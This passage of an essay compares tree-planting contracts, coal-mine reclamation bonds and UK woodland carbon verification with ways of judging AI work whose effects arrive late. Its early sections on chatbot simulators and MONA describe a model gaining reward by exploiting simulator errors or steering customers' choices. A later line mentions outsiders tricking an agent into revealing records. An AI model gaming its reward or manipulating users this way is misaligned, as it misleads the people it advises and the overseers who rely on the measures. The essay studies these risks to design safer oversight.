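The purchases were imaginary, and the chatbots were small models that are now old. The consequences were also simple, since a television either had 8K resolution or didn't. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that advice with complicated, long-term effects would need a more elaborate simulation.

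The simulation is itself an early indicator. Its main advantage is that the chatbot can't change a product's simulated features by describing them well. But training will still favour advice that benefits from the simulator's mistakes. If the simulator checks only resolution, a chatbot could score well by recommending an 8K television that breaks after a year.

The method also seems to conflict with MONA, which keeps later results out of the overseer's approval so that a model can't gain by influencing them, but in the shopping task the chatbot gains by influencing what the customer buys. This is fairly safe when the simulator can check whether the product is suitable, but riskier when the advice leads to a long chain of events, because the chatbot could learn to steer people towards whatever the simulator wrongly predicts will go well.

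### Forecasts instead of waiting

A sponsor could also ask a forecaster to predict the outcome. The forecaster can use information that a fixed formula leaves out. If the department in the watering example told a sensible forecaster that the contractor was about to stop watering, the forecaster would predict less than 48% cover.

AI systems have become good enough at short-term forecasting to make it cheap to judge work before its outcome is known. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots. The professional team won by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally skilled, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

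Individual professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten. The choice of bots also mattered, since a team of all 274 bots scored about 12 points per question below the professionals. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on another benchmark. Superforecasters are people with exceptionally good records of prediction.

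The Metaculus questions resolved within months, and success on them doesn't establish that a forecaster can predict a forest's condition decades later. Suppose two forecasters estimate the chance that a young woodland will keep its legal protection through each three-month period, one at 99% and the other at 99.5%. Across 100 woodlands, the first expects an average of 1 to lose protection in the next three months and the second expects 0.5, so a single season's results could hardly show who is right. But over 30 years, or 120 such periods, the first estimate implies that 30% of the woodlands will keep their protection (0.99¹²⁰), while the second implies 55%.

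Long-term forecasters also get little chance to learn from their mistakes. Someone who answers 100 questions about the next three months can find out by the end of the season whether they were overconfident, but someone who predicts canopy cover in 2056 may never find out. By then, a new pest, a change of government or a drier climate could alter how forests grow in ways that no short-term question tested.

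It would help to ask forecasters about earlier events on the path to the outcome, such as whether the village will still be paying its forest guard in two years, or whether at least half of the trees will be alive one dry season after the last watering. For an AI agent's code, a sponsor could ask whether the library's maintainers will have to undo the change within six months. What happens would show whether the project is on course and which forecasters deserve trust, but the sponsor would still need evidence from older projects to link these events to the final outcome.

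Forecasts are most useful when the contractor's pay doesn't depend on them. A contractor who earned more for a more favorable forecast would have a reason to send the forecaster flattering photographs and not mention any plan to stop watering the trees.

### Choosing and rechecking indicators

A sponsor can use the following procedure for trees or for AI systems:

1. **List the causal steps between the work and the outcome.** For woodland that is meant to supply fodder, seedlings must take root, animals must stay out, trees must survive a dry season without help, and villagers must have the right to cut branches. Choose at least one measure for each step that could fail. A survival count alone would miss a dispute over who may use the trees.

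2. **Test the measures on old cases, including failures.** Use only what people knew at the time, because a survey ten years later may pick up the results of success. With 20 old projects, a department could build its formula from 12 and try to predict the other eight. If the predictions are typically wrong by 15 points of canopy, they can't settle a choice between two contractors whose forecasts differ by five.

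3. **Keep some measures out of the reward.** The department might pay for survival and also measure root depth on randomly chosen plots, without paying for it. If survival jumps by 30 points and the roots are no deeper than before, someone should find out why before forecasting more forest. A company could reward a coding agent for passing tests and separately ask a programmer how easy the code would be to change. If the programmer's answers later become part of the reward, the company will need another independent measure.

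4. **Recheck the measures when the method of work changes.** A new watering scheme, a different species or a new AI model can each break an old relationship, as newer models did for the Remote Labor Index's AI judge. A department that wants to try watering could water a random half of its plots, stop, and count the trees on both halves after the next dry season before using the old formula again.

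## Keeping the work open until the outcome can be measured

An early indicator will sometimes be wrong, and the planting contractor may have been paid and left before anyone finds out. Two existing schemes keep someone responsible for longer. One requires American coal companies to guarantee that they will restore the land they mine, and the other makes British landowners wait for final certification of the carbon their new woodland stores.

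### A guarantee before mining starts

Surface mining strips away soil and rock to reach coal. Before a US company disturbs the ground, it must give the regulator a bond, a financial guarantee that it will restore the land. Under the federal rules in eCFR's *Bond and Insurance Requirements for Surface Coal Mining and Reclamation Operations*, the bond must be large enough for the regulator to finish the work if the company doesn't. The regulator adjusts the amount as costs change.

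A company can deposit cash or other assets, or buy a surety bond, in which an insurer promises to pay. *Reclamation Bonds* (Early and Gorton, 2022) cites a 2017 government survey that found regulators held about $10.2 billion in guarantees for coal mines, 76% of it in surety bonds. A financially strong company may instead give a self-bond, which is only its own promise to pay. If the company's finances later fall below the required standard, it has 90 days to find another guarantee, but by then insurers may not want to cover it.

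The regulator releases the bond in phases. With a $1 million bond, it can release $600,000 once the company has refilled and reshaped the site and controlled the drainage. After plants are established, it can release more but must keep enough to pay someone else to replant. If replanting would cost $250,000, it could release at most another $150,000. It keeps the rest until the company has met every requirement and its period of responsibility has ended. North Dakota releases the money more slowly, with 40% after grading and another 20% after the company has spread the soil, according to *North Dakota's Bond Release Verification Requirements* (Welch, 2021).

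The period of responsibility lasts at least five years where average annual rain and snowfall exceeds 26 inches (66 cm), and at least ten years in drier places. Land damaged by an earlier mine can qualify for shorter periods. The period begins only after the last year of extra seeding, fertilising or irrigation, according to the current eCFR text. If a company sows a site in 2027 and irrigates it until the end of 2029, a five-year period would run from 2030 to the end of 2034. Under this rule, the contractor in the earlier example could not pass by watering seedlings until the inspection and then stopping.

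Another rule prevents a company from passing the final check by replanting a dead plantation just beforehand. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), the regulator counts only healthy trees and shrubs that have been in place for at least two growing seasons. At least 80% of the plants counted must have been there for 60% of the minimum period, or three years out of five. If a site needs 1,000 trees, the company can meet this rule by showing that it planted fewer than 200 in the last three years and none in the last two growing seasons.

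Replanting within these limits doesn't restart the period. Environmental groups argued in court that it should, but the court upheld the rule, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1990). Restarting the period for every replacement would have given companies a reason to leave gaps unfilled.

If a company defaults, the regulator collects the bond and uses it to restore the land. The company still owes any shortfall, though a bankrupt one may never pay it.

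### Ten years of the wrong thing

The guarantee made companies meet the standards, but for decades the standards favoured grass over trees. Companies had to control erosion quickly and couldn't get the second part of the bond back while too much sediment was washing off the site. They could control erosion by smoothing and compacting the ground with heavy machines and covering it with dense grass. But tree roots grow poorly in compacted soil, and thick grass takes light and water from seedlings. A company that planted trees also had to prove how long they had been there, so grassland was the safer way to recover its money.

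The federal regulator, the Office of Surface Mining (OSM), held workshops between 1999 and 2002 and asked whether its own rules discouraged companies from choosing forestry. OSM's *Topsoil Replacement and Revegetation Success Standards* (2005) proposed five changes, including some to the rules on topsoil and on counting trees. The final rule, published in the Federal Register in 2006, let companies count trees that had seeded themselves and no longer required proof of each tree's age. OSM said this would remove "a significant impediment to reforestation of mined lands".

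Practice was changing too. In 2004, OSM and seven states had started the Appalachian Regional Reforestation Initiative, which encouraged companies to leave at least four feet (1.2 metres) of loose soil, plant native hardwoods and sow ground cover that would compete less with the trees.

OSM's statements are good evidence that the rules discouraged planting forest, since a regulator has little reason to exaggerate its own mistakes. They don't show how much forest was lost as a result. Grass was also cheap, and some landowners wanted pasture, so many companies might have chosen grass even under better rules.

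### One hectare under the Woodland Carbon Code

The Woodland Carbon Code is a voluntary standard for new woodland in the UK. A landowner who joins commits to a project lasting 40 to 100 years. The current version, Woodland Carbon Code (2026), requires checks after five years, after 15 and then at least every ten years.

The scheme separates predicted carbon from measured carbon. Once the trees are planted and an independent body has approved the project, the landowner receives Pending Issuance Units, each representing one tonne of carbon dioxide that the trees are expected to absorb. A company can buy these units but can't count them against its emissions. After a successful check, they become Woodland Carbon Units, which a company can count. One unit in five goes into a shared reserve, called the buffer, to cover later losses.

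*Using the carbon calculator* (Woodland Carbon Code, 2025) gives the example of a ten-hectare wood that is predicted to absorb 4,258 tonnes by year 60. The owner can sell 3,327 of those tonnes, or 333 per hectare. The average price of a pending unit in 2025 was £28.32, according to the Woodland Carbon Code, so selling them all at once would bring in about £9,400 per hectare.

The table follows one hectare of such a wood, where the owner planned to establish 1,600 trees. The survey results and the storm are invented. The thresholds come from the Woodland Carbon Code's *Verification* page.

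| Year | What happens | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The owner registers before work starts, then plants | The owner can sell pending units |
| 5 | A survey finds 1,280 living trees, 80% of the plan | Amber rating: the owner must fill the gaps. At 90% the rating could be green, and below 70% it would be red |
| 15 | The trees have absorbed 45 tonnes, but the forecast was 60 | Red rating: 15 pending units fail. Of the other 45, the reserve receives 9 and buyers 36 |
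| 20 | A storm knocks down part of the wood | The owner reports the loss within six months |
| 25 | The wood holds 10 tonnes less than at year 15 | The scheme cancels 10 reserve units, and buyers keep their verified units |
| 35, 45, 55 | Further checks | Any new growth earns verified units |
| 60 | A final independent check | The scheme cancels the project's remaining reserve units, and monitoring ends |

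At year 15, a buyer who had paid for all 48 saleable pending units would receive only 36 verified ones. The reserve doesn't cover the other 12, so whether the owner must compensate the buyer depends on the sales contract. After the storm, the owner must replace one unit before earning more, because the reserve had received nine units from the hectare and covered a loss of ten. If the owner had caused the loss by felling too early, the owner would have to replace all ten.

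Early results are encouraging. Woodland Carbon Code's *What you can buy* reports that, as of June 2024, 78% of projects had passed the five-year check with a green rating, while 18% were rated amber and 4% red. However, the check compares living trees with the planned density, which leaves out the extra trees owners plant to allow for losses. An owner who planted 2,000 trees to establish 1,600 could lose 28% of them and still have 90% of the planned number.

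The later stages are almost untested. Woodland Carbon Code's *Our impact across the UK* lists 907 approved projects at the end of March 2026. Of these, 231 had passed the five-year check and two had reached the year-15 check, both using self-assessment, a cheaper option that doesn't turn pending units into verified ones. There were about 14.2 million pending units and 12,700 verified ones. Nobody yet knows how accurate the forecasts are, or whether a 20% reserve would cover the losses if a storm or disease hit many woods at once.

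### When to pay the contractor

Suppose a contractor spends $1,500 to plant a hectare and $200 a year to look after it for five years, for a total of $2,500. The sponsor will pay $3,000. It could pay the full amount when the trees are planted, or after five years if enough of them are alive. Or it could pay $1,500 at planting, $500 after two years and $1,000 after five, with the last two payments depending on survival.

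| | All on planting | In stages | All after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most the contractor has to fund after planting day | Nothing | $500 | $2,500 |
| Loss if drought kills the trees after four years | Sponsor $3,000 | Sponsor $2,000, contractor $300 | Contractor $2,300 |
| Money the sponsor still holds if the contractor disappears after planting | Nothing | $1,500 | $3,000 |
| Who can afford to take part | Almost any contractor | Firms with some savings | Large firms, or those that can borrow cheaply |

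Staged payment works here because the contractor always has more to gain by staying. After planting, care will cost the contractor another $1,000 but earn $1,500. If the sponsor had paid in full at planting, the contractor would save $1,000 by leaving. With staged payment, if the contractor leaves anyway, the sponsor can use the unpaid $1,500 to hire someone else.

Payment at the end protects the sponsor best but makes the work more expensive. If the contractor borrows at 10% a year, the debt will reach about $3,640 per hectare by the fifth year, so a price of $3,000 per hectare would leave a loss. For 100 hectares, the contractor would have to raise $250,000 before being paid. A bond can protect a sponsor who pays at planting, but only contractors with spare money or a good record can provide one.

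British landowners face a similar choice. They can sell future carbon upfront or wait and sell carbon the trees have already stored, as Farm Advisory Service's *How to Release Income from Woodland Carbon* (2020) explains. More than 99% of the units sold are pending units, which represent future carbon. This suggests that few owners can wait, although there are few verified units to sell. England's Woodland Carbon Guarantee made waiting less risky by offering owners a guaranteed price for verified carbon every five or ten years until 2055/56, according to the Forestry Commission's *Getting Started with the Woodland Carbon Guarantee*. The scheme opened in 2020, but Woodland Carbon Code's *Sell your carbon units* page lists it as closed.

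Repeated checks also cost small projects more per hectare, which favours large ones. If a check cost £2,000, it would add £200 per hectare to a ten-hectare wood but only £10 to a 200-hectare one. The February 2026 minutes in Woodland Carbon Code's *Advisory board* (2026) show participants discussing how to cut these costs. Two of them explained that the UK's accreditation process suits large international schemes and requires a disproportionate number of checks for the Code.

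### Delayed effects of AI-written code

Software can also look better at first than it does later. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) studied open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. They matched 806 projects that had added Cursor's settings files between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 similar projects that hadn't.

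The study used difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed over the same period. Suppose automatic code checkers gave 100 warnings in each group at the start. If warnings rose to 143 in the projects that adopted Cursor and 110 in the others, the estimated effect would be a 30% increase (143 / 110). Looking only at the projects that adopted Cursor would have given 43%.

In the first month after adoption, projects added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. That gain had disappeared after two months. Warnings rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%, and both increases persisted. Further analysis suggested that these problems then slowed the projects. A manager who judged the tool after one month would have seen most of the benefit but little of the harm.

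The comparison assumes that both groups would have changed the same way without Cursor. A team might adopt Cursor as it starts a large new feature, which would make the code more complex anyway. He and colleagues reduced this risk by matching projects on their previous six months of activity, and complexity still rose after they accounted for the pace of work. Even so, warnings and complexity are only signs of future trouble, and current agents may write cleaner code than those of early 2025.

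*SlopCodeBench* (2026) tests an agent's code by having the agent extend it as the requirements change. The instructions describe only what the program must do, so the agent chooses the design and then has to build on it. The benchmark measures whether the program works, how much of the code is redundant, and how much complexity builds up in functions that are already complex. The agent doesn't see these scores. In the benchmark's opening example, early shortcuts accumulate until the correctness score falls from 1.00 to 0.10. An acceptance test on the first version would have given that program full marks, though one example can't show how often such declines happen.

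### What to hold open when the worker is an AI system

An AI system has no deposit to lose, and its developer may replace it before its work fails. Only a person or company can be liable for the result. This should usually be the company that deploys the system, because it chose the task, the permissions and the tests. If the model caused the failure, that company could seek compensation from the developer.

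The mining rules suggest that if another programmer would charge $20,000 to repair a system, the customer should hold back at least that much until the risk has passed. A small deployer may need insurance to accept such terms, and an insurer would need records of past failures to set a price.

A customer can also increase an agent's permissions in stages, for example by letting it first suggest changes, then edit a copy of the customer's software, and finally edit the live system. A developer could do the same with a whole model, reviewing it before staff use it and again before release. Permission should apply only to one version of the model. A replacement should start again at an earlier stage, much as irrigation restarts the waiting period at a mine.

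Passing one stage is evidence only about the dangers that can arise during it. An agent that has worked safely for 200 employees may never have encountered an outsider trying to trick it into revealing customer records.

Customers can keep the old software and switch back to it if the new software fails, whereas foresters can't undo a failed planting season. But switching back won't recall sent emails or recover deleted records, so sending emails and deleting records need a person's approval for longer than actions that can be undone.

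To trace a failure years later, the customer needs the exact model version, its instructions, its work log, the test results and a record of later changes by other people. Without these, the deployer and the next programmer can blame each other. Someone also has to be responsible for each follow-up date, because the manager who ordered the work may have left by then.

Results that arrive after a model has been retired can still improve its successor. Rewarding a model directly for distant outcomes carries the danger that MONA is designed to avoid, so it is safer to turn each late failure into a new test or a better instruction for reviewers. The customer should keep some of these tests private.

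### A timetable for one system

Suppose a library with ten branches agrees to pay a software firm $60,000 for a new membership system, and the firm uses an AI agent to write it. The library holds back half the price at release and pays it over the next three years.

| Date | Check | If it passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release: March 1, 2027 | The system passes hidden tests, including one with the clock set to 2028. Staff can restore the old system within an hour. An outside programmer makes a routine change and records the time: six hours | Pay $30,000 and start using the system at one branch | Keep the old system and pay nothing yet |
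| Three months: June 1, 2027 | Errors per 1,000 transactions are no higher than at the nine branches still using the old system | Pay $9,000 and extend it to all branches | Return the branch to the old system. The firm makes repairs at its own cost, and the three months start again |
| One year: March 1, 2028 | The system issued cards correctly on February 29. An outside programmer makes a change similar to the first in no more than nine hours | Pay $9,000 and shut down the old system | Keep the old system available. The firm simplifies the code before receiving the payment |
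| Three years: March 1, 2030 | The system has survived the database supplier's updates, and repairs have cost less than $6,000 in total | Pay the last $12,000 and end the firm's responsibility | Use the $12,000 to hire another firm |

At each date, the library also records which tests predicted the result and uses those tests in its next contract. If the firm closes in 2029, the library will still have $12,000 and the records another programmer would need. The money may not cover a complete replacement, so a library that depends heavily on the system should hold back more or ask for a surety bond.

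The firm could try to protect its final payment by refusing every change to the software, as coal companies protected their bonds by sowing grass. The library should therefore write into the contract the changes it expects, such as a new type of card each year, and count a refusal to make them as a failure.
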